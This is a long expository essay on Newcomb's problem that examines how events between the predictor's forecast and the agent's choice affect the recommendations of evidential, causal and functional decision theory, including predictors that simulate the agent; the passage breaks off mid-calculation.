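# Newcomb's Problem When Something Happens Between the Prediction and the Choice

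## The standard problem and the time between prediction and choice

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the part of philosophy that asks what makes a choice rational. An agent may take one box or two. A predictor has already put a large prize in one of the boxes, or left that box empty, depending on which choice it expected. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) reports that the philosopher Robert Nozick learned of it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party. Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers have disagreed about the answer ever since.

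In Nozick's version the first box holds $1,000 and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the second box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). If the predictor expects her to one-box, it puts the million in the second box; if it expects her to two-box, it leaves that box empty. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor has almost always been right. Nozick made both boxes opaque, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out. Later writers usually put the $1,000 in a transparent box, which changes nothing in the reasoning and leaves "the opaque box" as a handy name for the other one. Write m for the million and k for the visible thousand. The four payoffs are:

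| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*Classical Philosophical Arguments*, Spencer's review of a 2018 collection on the problem, quotes Nozick's remark that the people he asked split almost evenly, each half thinking the other silly. It also reports a 2014 survey of philosophers in which about 55% of respondents took a side, and about 60% of those were two-boxers. Readers of *Scientific American* leaned the other way. *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner's 1974 column, printed Nozick's count of the first 148 letters: 89 for one box, 37 for both, and 22 that proposed cheating or rejected the set-up.

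### The two arguments

The case for two-boxing starts from the fact that the boxes have already been filled. If the opaque box contains the million, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 and one-boxing $1,000,000. If it is empty, two-boxing brings $1,000 and one-boxing nothing. Two-boxing brings $1,000 more in either case, so it dominates one-boxing, and the agent needn't know how likely each case is. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better. She would signal "both" whatever she had seen, so the agent already knows what someone with all the facts would advise.

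The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. If the agent takes one box, the predictor almost certainly foresaw that and put the million in. If she takes both, it almost certainly foresaw that too, and she gets $1,000. The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument is that one-boxers foreseeably end up richer. Two-boxing no longer dominates if the same four payoffs are sorted by whether the prediction was right. If it was right, one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000. If it was wrong, one-boxing yields nothing and two-boxing yields $1,001,000.

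Dominance reasoning sometimes goes wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who doesn't study because he reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he will pass or fail. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. An obvious repair is to allow dominance arguments only where the probabilities of the states don't vary with the act, which would exclude Newcomb's problem, where they do. Nozick formulated that repair and then rejected it.

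Nozick's reason was a case about a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also inclines them towards scholarship; T did not. The man would rather be an academic than play baseball, whether or not he will die young, but choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, since nothing the man does now can change who his father was. If that is right, an act must influence the state, not just correlate with it, to block a dominance argument.

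Nozick wrote that an easy parallel doesn't settle a hard case, because whatever makes the hard case hard may also be a reason to decide it differently. One-boxers who resist the parallel usually start by pointing out that a predictor, unlike a gene, forecasts a person's reasoning.

### What each theory calculates

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) turn the two arguments into general rules. Both average the payoffs of an act over the possible states of the world. As Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, sets them out, they differ only in the weights, where A is an act and the S are states that the act doesn't influence:

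EDT: value of A = Σ Pr(S | A) × value(A and S)

CDT: value of A = Σ Pr(S) × value(A and S)

EDT weights each state by its probability given the act, so it favours the act whose performance would be the best news. CDT weights each state by its probability regardless of the act, so it favours the act that the agent can expect to cause the best results.

Now let R be the predictor's accuracy, the chance that the forecast is right given whichever act the agent performs. Take R = 0.99 and assume that each extra dollar is worth as much to the agent as the last. For EDT:

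One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

For CDT, let p be the agent's probability that the million is already in the box:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

p depends on both R and how likely the agent thinks she is to one-box. If she puts that likelihood at 50%, p is 0.5 and the two values are $500,000 and $501,000. If she puts it at 10%, p falls to 0.108 and the values are $108,000 and $109,000. The values depend heavily on her estimate, but they always differ by $1,000.

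How good must the predictor be before EDT recommends one box? Let a be the probability that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that the agent one-boxes, and let b be the probability that it expected one-boxing, given that she two-boxes. One-boxing is then worth am. Two-boxing is worth b(m + k) + (1 − b)k, which simplifies to bm + k. So EDT recommends one-boxing only if

a − b > k/m = 0.001.

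When the predictor is equally accurate about both acts, a is R and b is 1 − R, so the condition becomes 2R − 1 > 0.001, or R > 0.5005, which is barely better than chance. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that even if the large prize were only ten times the small one, any accuracy above 0.55 would be enough. Nozick presumed that with an accuracy of 0.6 everybody would take both boxes. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong about what people would do, and Gallow states the problem with a predictor who is right 60% of the time and still finds advocates of each choice.

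The condition depends on the gap between a and b, and a predictor can have a good overall record with no gap at all. If 99% of agents two-box and the predictor expects two-boxing every time, it is right 99% of the time, yet a and b are both zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Isaac Levi raised this difficulty in 1975. Neal responds by requiring accuracy R for each act separately, and the worked examples with R = 0.99 make the same assumption. The gap is then 0.98, which is 980 times the minimum for EDT to recommend one-boxing, so an event would have to destroy almost all of the link between prediction and choice to change EDT's recommendation.

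*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) proposed a third rule, functional decision theory (FDT), to replace both CDT and EDT. An agent who follows FDT chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure, rather than a single bodily act, and the predictor has a model of that same procedure. In a causal graph of the problem, the agent's predisposition leads both to her act and to the forecast. CDT evaluates an act by an imagined intervention, an outside cause that sets the act and cuts its dependence on its usual causes, so the forecast stays the same. FDT intervenes further back, on the output of the procedure, so the act and the predictor's model of it change together. With R = 0.99, this gives the same figures as EDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so FDT recommends one box. FDT differs from the usual form of EDT when a gene or a lesion produces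 the correlation, because neither contains a model of anyone's reasoning. FDT's verdict in Newcomb's problem relies on a graph that someone has drawn by hand, because Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for working out which things depend on a decision procedure in this way. They acknowledge this and rank it as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

### Why there has to be an interval

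The order of events in the standard problem is this:

examination → forecast → boxes filled → interval → choice

The interval is the time after the predictor fills the boxes and before the agent chooses. Neal, who wants a version of the problem that someone could actually stage, gives each step a place. The predictor examines the participant in one room, makes its forecast and fills the boxes, after which nobody can change the contents. Only then does the participant enter a second room, with ample time and with pencil and paper. She may have thought about the problem before, but she is free to reconsider it and may reach a different conclusion. (Neal means "free" in the everyday sense, which need not exclude determinism.)

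Without the interval, EDT and CDT would no longer disagree. If the agent did all her thinking before the prediction, while the predictor observed her, deciding on one box could help cause the million to be there, and CDT would have its own reason to recommend that decision. Some of Gardner's readers saw this and said that if the predictor made its prediction after they had begun to consider the problem, they would do their best to settle on one box. A few hoped to switch to both at the last minute, and Nozick commented that they underestimated the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that a causal decision theorist can approve of cultivating a disposition to one-box before the predictor examines the agent, and still hold that two-boxing is the rational act once the boxes have been filled. Here and below, an agent's disposition is what she would choose if nothing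 happened in the interval.

I don't think the interval between prediction and choice favours two-boxing, though one might suspect that Neal's conditions do, because he argues for two-boxing in every version that doesn't involve simulating the agent.

 Yudkowsky and Soares, who recommend one box, likewise stipulate that the predictor "has already made her prediction and left".

Some philosophers doubt that the agent's choice is still open during the interval. According to Neal, Wolfgang Spohn holds that even an agent who has never heard of the problem decides before the prediction, because her later thinking only brings out a latent view. Neal replies that people do reconsider and change their minds. This fits ordinary experience but doesn't quite answer Spohn. A predictor with a high R has to foresee most changes of mind from the examination, and a foreseeable change of mind looks a lot like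 a latent view coming out.

James Joyce's definition is stricter than Neal's, which requires only that the predictions be accurate at the rate R, by whatever method. As Gallow summarizes Joyce's definition, the agent must be certain that she will perform an act if and only if her brain was in the matching state at an earlier time, and the forecast must correlate with that state. If an event could change her choice without the earlier state reflecting it, she would no longer face Newcomb's problem in Joyce's sense.

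He does require that nothing the agent learns or notices while deliberating change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy, given either act. Neal shows how easily this condition fails with a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, because her already knowing that she is a graduate student screens it off. With a and b equal, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

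Tossing a coin can have the same effect. Suppose half of all agents one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee how the randomizing comes out. Its accuracy is 0.8. But an agent who has decided to one-box with probability 0.8 can infer that the million is there, however her own randomizing comes out. Nozick excluded such cases by stipulating that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to randomize. Neal finds the rule unmotivated, though he agrees that agents in the standard problem seldom have a reason to toss a coin.

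### What can happen in the interval

Between the prediction and the choice, a third party may threaten the agent to push her towards one option. Something outside her may force the choice, so that her disposition no longer decides it. A hidden intervener may look for an early sign of what she is about to do and act on it. She may learn something about the contents of the box, or be offered a bet on them. Or she may only go on thinking, and perhaps commit herself.

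Gardner's readers found some of these themselves. One imagined a man who could scan the boxes with a device and would never open an empty one. Another proposed that the agent, before choosing, charge a bystander $10,000 for the contents of whatever the agent was about to take. George Fredericks, a physicist, objected that no predictor could know about every light signal that would reach the agent's eyes between the prediction and the choice.

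Such an event can affect the choice by changing the payoffs, as a threat or a bet does, or by changing the gap between a and b. An agent who follows EDT has to consider both, but one who follows CDT can ignore the gap as long as two-boxing still pays $1,000 more whatever the box contains.

The event's effect also depends on whether the predictor foresaw it, that is, took it into account in the forecast. The reader with the scanning device assumed that the predictor hadn't, and Nozick asked what would prevent the predictor from doing so. A threat that the predictor foresaw has already helped to determine what is in the box, while an unforeseen threat can change only what the agent takes.

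## What the predictor's model includes

Whether the predictor foresaw an event depends on how it makes its forecasts. The story needs to mention only the predictor's record if nothing happens between the prediction and the choice. But after an intervening event, two predictors with the same record can leave the agent with very different choices.

### Forecasts from statistics

Neal describes a predictor that anyone with enough money and few scruples could set up. It sorts people into categories by factors such as birthplace, philosophy courses and brain volume, and it has data on how often people in each category one-box.

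Suppose 80% of people belong to a large group in which 5% one-box, and the other 20% belong to a small group in which 55% one-box. If a predictor forecasts each group's majority choice, it will be correct for 89% of two-boxers but only 73% of one-boxers. Neal wants the same accuracy for both, so his predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large group. It is then correct for 77% of both one-boxers and two-boxers. At R = 0.77, the expected value under EDT is $770,000 for one-boxing and $231,000 for two-boxing.

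Two other sets of proportions give maximum accuracies of 0.707 and 0.941. Neal made up all these proportions to illustrate the method, and he claims only that the accuracy for real people would be well above the 0.5005 that EDT needs. An experiment that Shafir and Tversky published in 1992 provides a little evidence for this. They told 40 participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each decide whether to cooperate. 65% of the participants took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. As Neal points out, these figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy, since Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

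Neal has the predictor get its percentages by putting a sample of people through staged trials, because people who are only asked what they would do might choose differently with real money in front of them. The predictor lies to them about its record and repeats the trials with other claimed accuracies until the claim matches what it can achieve. The percentages therefore describe people who deliberated in that setting. If none of them got a phone call while they were thinking, the percentages are no guide to someone who does. If one in a hundred got a call, their choices are mixed in with those of the other ninety-nine. A forecast from categories can therefore account for a later event only if it also happened to people in the sample, and then only on average.

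The agent's own knowledge also matters. If she knows that she belongs to the small group and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in it, that knowledge screens off her act, as it did for the philosophy student. If she has no idea which group she is in, the 0.77 figure still applies. Such ignorance is implausible if the groups are defined by birthplace, but plausible if they are defined by brain volume. Neal also works out an intermediate case, with R = 0.7 and groups of 80% and 20%, in which the agent knows her group but has no idea how often its members one-box. She should put the predictor's accuracy at about 0.72 if she is in the large group and 0.63 if she is in the small one. EDT recommends one box either way.

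### Forecasts from a scan or a rule

A predictor could give the agent a personality test or scan her brain, but either would record her state at only one moment, and her choice also depends on what happens to her afterwards. For example, Neal notes that a memory may happen to surface, or her pencil lead may break while she is working out a sum. He thinks the predictor would have to simulate her thoughts to reach an accuracy of 0.9999 despite such small accidents. It would then also need to know the contents of both rooms, and somebody must have sealed the rooms off from the outside world. Even with a perfect scan, the predictor can foresee only what follows from her state and surroundings at the time, which may include some later changes of mind but not a phone call from outside.

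A predictor might instead know the agent's rule for responding to each circumstance, for example to one-box if nobody interferes and two-box if a friend argues for it. This suits FDT, because the mathematical function that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind can have a different output for each input. But to predict the actual choice, the predictor must also know which circumstance will occur.

### Why Neal takes both boxes

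EDT recommends taking one box against the category predictor, but Neal argues that taking both is right. He starts from a well-known case in which a lesion both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Susan would enjoy smoking, and as far as Neal knows, everyone agrees that she should. Many defenders of EDT say that EDT recommends it too, because once she notices her craving, smoking gives her no further evidence of the lesion. Neal then changes the case so that everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects only which decision rule people follow. Smoking is now new evidence of the lesion, but Neal thinks that Susan should still smoke.

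His next step is an impersonal Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes a single forecast for the whole population. It fills everybody's box if most people would one-box, and nobody's if most would two-box. Participants learn that the proportion of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, but not which. Let R be 0.8, and take an agent who starts at even odds and regards herself as typical. If she one-boxes, her probability that most people would do so is

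(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The same calculation for two-boxing also gives 0.8, so EDT recommends one box, as it does in the standard problem. But the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument doesn't apply here, because no one-boxer ends up richer than a two-boxer from the same population. All the opaque boxes in a population have the same contents, and the two-boxers get another $1,000.

In the standard problem, the predictor treats people differently, and the one-boxers really do leave richer. Neal doesn't think this matters. He imagines a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, reading and much else, and a predictor who uses some of these differences to predict choices with an accuracy of 0.8. The agent doesn't know which differences the predictor uses, or how they affect anyone's choice. Neal argues that if she did know, two-boxing would clearly be right. Since this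 would be true whichever differences the predictor used and however they affected choices, he concludes that two-boxing is also right when she doesn't know.

Neal discusses John Pollock's version of this argument, in which the common cause is a single gene and a test for it costs $500. The agent should take both boxes whichever variant the test reveals, so Pollock concludes that she should take both now and save the $500. Neal adds that the offer of a test must come by luck, after the prediction, and to very few people. If many participants had the option, their choices would spoil the data behind the forecasts. The argument therefore requires that the predictor didn't foresee the test.

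Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, rejects the inference from the informed agent to the uninformed one. He argues that her act is evidence about the box only before the test, so she faces two different problems and may rationally act differently in them. Assuming that this difference is irrelevant, he says, begs the question against EDT. His objection seems logically correct, and it leaves the impersonal problem as the best part of Neal's case. A one-boxer can reply that populations of one-boxers are richer than populations of two-boxers, but the agent's choice can't move her from one kind of population to the other, and within her own population one-boxing can only make her $1,000 poorer.

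FDT has trouble with category predictors for a different reason. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill points out that a predictor needn't model anyone's reasoning. It could go by nationality, if Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or it could paint the transparent box in the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. On the most natural reading, FDT treats such links as mere statistical correlations and so recommends two-boxing. Abram Demski suggested to MacAskill that one could accept that result, but the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works.

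MacAskill adds that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of link. Suppose some physical process in people makes them one-box and also, by a purely mechanical route, puts the money in their boxes. FDT recommends two-boxing. If instead somebody looks at the process, sees that it will lead to one-boxing and puts the money in by hand, FDT would presumably switch to one-boxing, though it is hard to see why the extra person should matter so much. Neal's verdicts also depend on the method, since he makes an exception for simulators. EDT can ignore the method as long as R holds for the chooser, and CDT can as long as nothing she does now affects the box.

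### What the forecast is about

Suppose an agent would one-box if left alone, but would two-box if a friend called and argued for it. The friend might call after the predictor has filled the boxes.

A predictor might forecast only her disposition, which is what she would do if nothing happened between the prediction and the choice. It would then expect her to one-box and put the million in the opaque box. If the friend calls, she takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000, even though the predictor was right about her disposition.

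Another predictor forecasts her act taking everything into account, including the call if there is going to be one. The extreme case would be a God who foreknows her act, and Craig uses Newcomb's problem to illustrate this question of divine foreknowledge and human freedom. Neal excludes any being that sees the future directly, so his predictor would have to find out about the friend by ordinary means.

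A predictor that forecasts her response to every possible event predicts that she will one-box if nobody calls and two-box if somebody does. It therefore needs a rule for whether to fill the opaque box, such as putting the million in only if she would one-box in every circumstance. Under that rule, the box is empty even if nobody calls and she takes only that box.

| What the predictor forecasts | Friend calls, agent two-boxes | No call, agent one-boxes |
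|---|---|---|
| Her act if nothing happens | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her act all things considered | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Her response to every event (million only if she would always one-box) | $1,000 | $0 |

A predictor of dispositions and a predictor of acts make the same forecasts when nobody calls, so the agent can't tell from a long record of trials without calls which one she is facing. When her phone rings, she will usually have to guess whether the predictor knew it would.

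### How likely it must be that the predictor foresaw the event

Let p be the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw the event. (The p in the earlier CDT calculation was a different quantity.) If the predictor did foresee it, the forecast is right with probability R, whichever act she performs. If it didn't, assume that her act is now independent of the forecast, so that the probability that it expected one-boxing is some number f whatever she does. Assume also that her act is no evidence about p. As before, a and b are the probabilities that the predictor expected one-boxing, given that she one-boxes and given that she two-boxes:

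a = pR + (1 − p)f

b = p(1 − R) + (1 − p)f

a − b = p(2R − 1)

The unknown f cancels out. EDT recommends one-boxing if the gap exceeds k/m, which is 0.001. With R = 0.99, the condition is 0.98p > 0.001, so p must exceed about 0.00102, or roughly 1 in 980.

If p = 0.01 and f = 0.5, the agent is 99% sure that the predictor did not anticipate the event. One-boxing is then worth $504,900 and two-boxing $496,100, so EDT still recommends one-boxing. EDT would recommend two-boxing only if she were more than 99.89% sure. Few people could be that confident about what a mysterious predictor had failed to consider.

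This is largely because the large prize is so much bigger than the small one. If it were only ten times bigger, p would have to exceed 0.102, and an agent might be confident enough to two-box. The predictor's accuracy matters less. With Neal's figure of 0.77 and the usual prizes, the threshold rises only to about 0.00185. The value of p doesn't affect what CDT recommends.

The same formula works for FDT if p is narrowed to the credence that the predictor modelled how her decision procedure responds to this event. A predictor that expected the call because it had statistics on other people who got one would not count, at least on MacAskill's reading of the theory.

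Her act may still be correlated with the forecast after an event that the predictor missed, because the event may nudge people without erasing their dispositions. Suppose the predictor missed the call but read everyone's disposition with 99% accuracy, and that half of all agents were disposed to one-box. After the call, 60% of the agents disposed to one-box do so, as do 40% of the rest. One-boxing is then modest evidence of a one-boxing disposition, and so of a full box, with a at 0.598 and b at 0.402. The gap of 0.196 is nearly 200 times what EDT needs, even with p at zero.

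But this holds only for an agent who is unsure of her own disposition. If she knows that she was about to one-box when the phone rang, that knowledge screens off her act, and the assumption of independence is safe. An event could also reverse the link. If the call made everyone do the opposite of what they had been disposed to do, one-boxing would be evidence of an empty box, and EDT would recommend it to an agent unsure of her disposition only if p were above about 0.5005.

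The other assumption, that her act is no evidence about p, turns out to matter less. Write p₁ for her credence that the predictor foresaw the event given that she one-boxes, and p₂ for the same credence given that she two-boxes. Then

a − b = p₁(R − f) + p₂(f + R − 1).

As long as f is between 0.01 and 0.99, this is 0.98 times a weighted average of p₁ and p₂. EDT recommends one-boxing if both p₁ and p₂ are above 0.00102, and two-boxing if both are below it. The assumption can change EDT's recommendation only when one is above the threshold and the other is below it.

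They might do so if a predictor that foresaw the call had also arranged it and picked the most persuasive friend. Two-boxing would then suggest that the predictor had arranged the call, which makes p₂ higher than p₁. For an agent who was almost certain to one-box before the call, f is close to 0.99 and p₂ gets nearly all the weight. She would expect the million to be there unless the predictor had foreseen the call, and giving in to her friend would be evidence that it had.

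### Has the problem changed?

One might object that this is no longer about Newcomb's problem, because the agent was told that the predictor is right 99% of the time and now reasons as if that were false.

On Neal's definition the objection often succeeds, because the predictor must have accuracy R both over all participants and given everything that this agent knows. An unforeseen event can make the predictor unreliable for her without changing its overall accuracy. Suppose that friends call 1% of participants, and that the predictor is wrong about all of them and right about everyone else. It is right 99% of the time overall, but an agent whose friend has called should expect it to be wrong about her. Neal makes a related point about unusual people. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an agent can suspect that she belongs to a minority it can't predict, but this is much harder to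 believe if it is right 99.99% of the time.

The agent may still face a Newcomb problem even if the predictor is less accurate than advertised. With p = 0.01 and f = 0.5, she should expect the forecast to be right with probability 0.505, whichever act she performs. Neal accepts any R above 0.5005, so she could be said to face a Newcomb problem with a much less accurate predictor. With f = 0.9, the forecast is about 90% likely to be right if she one-boxes but only 11% likely if she two-boxes. This breaks Neal's rule that the accuracy be the same for both acts, but he adopts the rule for simplicity. According to Neal, Ahmed considers it essential that EDT and CDT conflict, and under the assumptions of the calculation they do whenever p is above 0.00102.

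Wolpert and Benford (2010) raise a more radical objection in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, arguing that the problem was never fully specified and that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how accurate it is given each act, and the agent fixes only how likely she is to perform each act. In the two-boxer's game, the predictor fixes how likely it is to make each forecast, and the agent chooses independently of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford prove that the two descriptions can't both be true of the same situation unless the agent is certain to perform one particular act. For example, if she two-boxes with probability 3/4 whatever the forecast was, the predictor can't be perfectly accurate, so in that sense she can change its accuracy.

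Neal replies that Wolpert and Benford's version of the two-boxer's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the defining feature of the problem. A two-boxer doesn't need that version anyway, because she can grant that the forecast depends statistically on her choice and deny only that her choice causes it. This is a good reply for the standard problem, but it doesn't help once something has happened that the predictor missed. If that event has made her choice independent of the forecast, she is in the two-boxer's game as Wolpert and Benford describe it, and p is her credence that she is still in the other game.

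Someone who stipulates that R is 0.99 given everything the agent knows, including the event, is therefore also assuming that either the predictor foresaw the event or the agent's choice still follows her disposition despite it. A two-boxer who wants a counterexample to EDT can't keep R at 0.99 if the event breaks the link between prediction and choice.

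## Predictors that simulate the agent

Neal makes his exception for simulators because he thinks CDT itself recommends taking only one box when the predictor simulates the agent. The agent may be the simulation. If she is, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

### Why CDT might recommend one box

Neal thinks near-perfect accuracy requires simulation, partly because statistics can't predict from the finest details of a brain. These details, such as the strengths of single connections between neurons, vary so much that the predictor has no earlier cases to compare them with. A simulating predictor would instead measure the agent's brain and body, run the simulation faster than real time, and fill the boxes according to what the simulated agent did, all before the real agent started to deliberate.

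Neal also assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not on what it is made of. If functionalism is true, an accurate simulation of the agent's thinking is also conscious. The simulated agent has the real agent's memories and seems to herself to be in the same room, so neither can tell whether she is real or simulated.

The agent therefore has to consider four possibilities. The table gives the real agent's winnings in each:

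| | She is real; the simulated agent took one box | She is real; the simulated agent took both | She is simulated; the real agent will take one box | She is simulated; the real agent will take both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in the first two columns, but one-boxing is better by $1,000,000 in the other two. Neither act dominates, so CDT has to weigh them by probability. Let s be the agent's credence that she is the simulation. CDT recommends one-boxing if

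s × m > (1 − s) × k,

that is, if s > k/(m + k) = 1/1001, or about 0.000999. Neal sets s at 1/2, and one-boxing is then better by $499,500. EDT also recommends one box, by a margin of $999,000 × R, or $989,010 at R = 0.99. EDT's margin is about twice as large because it counts what the agent's choice indicates about the other agent, while CDT counts only what her own choice brings about.

Neal published a shorter version in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he mentions that *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea some twenty years earlier. He used the argument to answer the objection that a friend who can see into the boxes would always advise taking both. If the agent is a simulation, the friend may not exist, and a friend who does exist and understands the situation will advise taking one box. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson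 had reached the same idea independently in a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, and a blogger called "Count Iblis" followed a month later. Aaronson repeated it in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) as the only justification for one-boxing that made sense to him. David Lewis, a two-boxer, had suggested in 1979 that a predictor might build a replica of him and watch what it did, but as Neal remarks, Lewis didn't ask how he would know that he wasn't the replica.

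### Does the predictor need a conscious simulation?

Aaronson argues that an agent can base her choice on anything she likes, such as whether the name of a childhood friend has an odd number of letters, so a predictor that reliably foresees the choice must be able to foresee everything else about her. He calls this task "you-complete" and counts anything that can do it as another copy of her.

Wolfgang, a commenter on the blog post, replied that the predictor has to forecast only which box the agent takes, and that this might involve only a small part of her brain. He added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether she knew it and accepted it. He seems right about an agent who one-boxes because of the argument. She could consult her childhood memories, but she may not, and her choice may be easy to predict without simulating her.

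Accurate simulation may also be impossible. Quantum physics rules out copying the exact state of a brain without disturbing it, as Neal acknowledges. A coarser copy might be good enough, but that is an empirical question nobody can answer yet. Neal guesses that such a copy could be conscious and very similar to the agent, but that some people's copies would often choose differently from them.

Neal assumes functionalism without defending it. Its opponents can hold that the simulation would be a "zombie", something that behaves like the agent but has no experiences. The agent knows that she has experiences, so she would know that she wasn't the simulation. Neal accepts that she should then treat the predictor like one that uses categories, and he would take both boxes.

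Let t be the agent's credence that the predictor ran a conscious simulation of her. To get from t to s, she must decide how to divide her credence when she doesn't know how many copies of her there are. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) illustrate the difficulty with a predictor that is 75% accurate. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent if the coin lands tails, and fills the box at random if it lands heads. On the "halfing" view, the agent gives tails a probability of 1/2 and splits that evenly between being real and being simulated, so s is 1/4. On the "thirding" view, she gives equal weight to the three positions she might be in (real after heads, real after tails, simulated after tails), so s is 1/3.

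In general, halfing gives s = t/2 and thirding gives s = t/(1 + t). CDT then recommends one-boxing if t is above about 0.002 for a halfer, or above 0.001 for a thirder. On either view, an agent who is 99% sure there is no conscious simulation of her should still take one box. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, the thresholds would rise to 0.18 and 0.1, and CDT would recommend two-boxing to an agent with ordinary scepticism about conscious simulations.

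The thirder's condition for one-boxing, t > k/m, is the same as EDT's in the standard problem. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability t and otherwise fills the box at random, its accuracy is R = (1 + t)/2, so t = 2R − 1. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions, the best policy to adopt in advance, by EDT's standard, is always one that CDT allows an agent who reasons like a thirder. One condition is that the forecast varies continuously with the agent's probability of one-boxing, which Nozick's rule against randomizing violates.

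Cooper and colleagues also suggest that the agent might identify with the prediction even if it isn't a simulation, because it will match what she does. If so, CDT could recommend taking one box against a category predictor too, and Neal's exception would cover the cases his rule was meant for. But an agent can be quite sure that she isn't an entry in a table of birthplaces, and it is hard to see why the entry's matching her choice should make her think she might be. FDT's argument for taking one box requires neither identifying with the prediction nor a conscious simulation.

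### Does the simulated agent care about the money?

The simulated agent will never spend the million, and the predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after she chooses. If she doesn't care about the real agent, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should choose as if she is. CDT then recommends taking both boxes and EDT recommends taking one, as in the standard problem.

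Neal doubts that such indifference is coherent. He argues that who a person is changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me", and not about people very like her, would have no reason to care about her own future. But an agent's future self will remember her and carry on her life, whereas the real agent doesn't carry on the life of the simulated one. A simulated agent could therefore reasonably care about her own future self and not about the real agent.

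But the argument requires very little sympathy. At s = 1/2, CDT recommends one-boxing if the simulated agent values an extra dollar for the real agent at more than a tenth of a cent. In 2006 Neal also offered a way to avoid relying on sympathy: suppose the agent always meant to give the money to charity, so that the real and simulated agents want the same thing. Neal's argument still gives a wholly selfish agent no reason to one-box.

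Another complaint is that the agent no longer faces Newcomb's problem. She is supposed to know that the predictor has already filled the boxes, but if she is the simulation, it hasn't filled them yet. Neal is willing to accept this. If such cases don't count, he says, there can be no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor. If they do count, CDT recommends taking one box in them. Either way, the appeal of one-boxing at very high accuracy would be no reason to prefer EDT to CDT.

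### An event that is missing from the simulation

Neal's figure of 1/2 rests on the assumption that nothing the agent knows is evidence about whether she is real or simulated. An event between the prediction and the choice can give her such evidence, because the simulation can contain only what the predictor knew or guessed about her surroundings.

Suppose the agent knows that the simulation included no phone call, and then her phone rings. She now knows that she is real, so s is zero. Taking one box would leave her $1,000 worse off than taking both, so CDT recommends both. The simulated agent heard no phone and so had a reason to take one box, which she probably did. The million is therefore probably there, and the real agent can expect to leave with $1,001,000. If she is sure enough of what she would have done without the call, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the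 box, and EDT recommends both boxes too.

She must know that the call was missing. Ordinary tests of reality don't help. As Aaronson points out, if she pinches herself to prove that she is real, the simulated agent does the same. A ringing phone isn't proof that she is real either if the predictor might have simulated one. Let p again be her credence that the predictor foresaw the event, and assume that it would then have put the call into the simulation. The real agent's phone certainly rings, and the simulated agent's rings with probability p. By the thirder's reasoning, her credence that she is simulated is s = p/(1 + p), and CDT recommends one-boxing if p > 0.001.

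For EDT, with R = 0.99, the threshold was about 0.00102. So when the predictor simulates the agent, followers of CDT and EDT need almost the same confidence that the predictor missed the event before they take both boxes. For CDT, this requirement depends entirely on the chance that the agent is the simulation.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that can't measure a brain perfectly might run several simulations and go by the majority. Neal works through a case with three. He supposes that the real agent and the simulated ones all randomize, each taking one box with probability x. The probability that at least two of the three simulated agents take one box is

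q = 3x²(1 − x) + x³,

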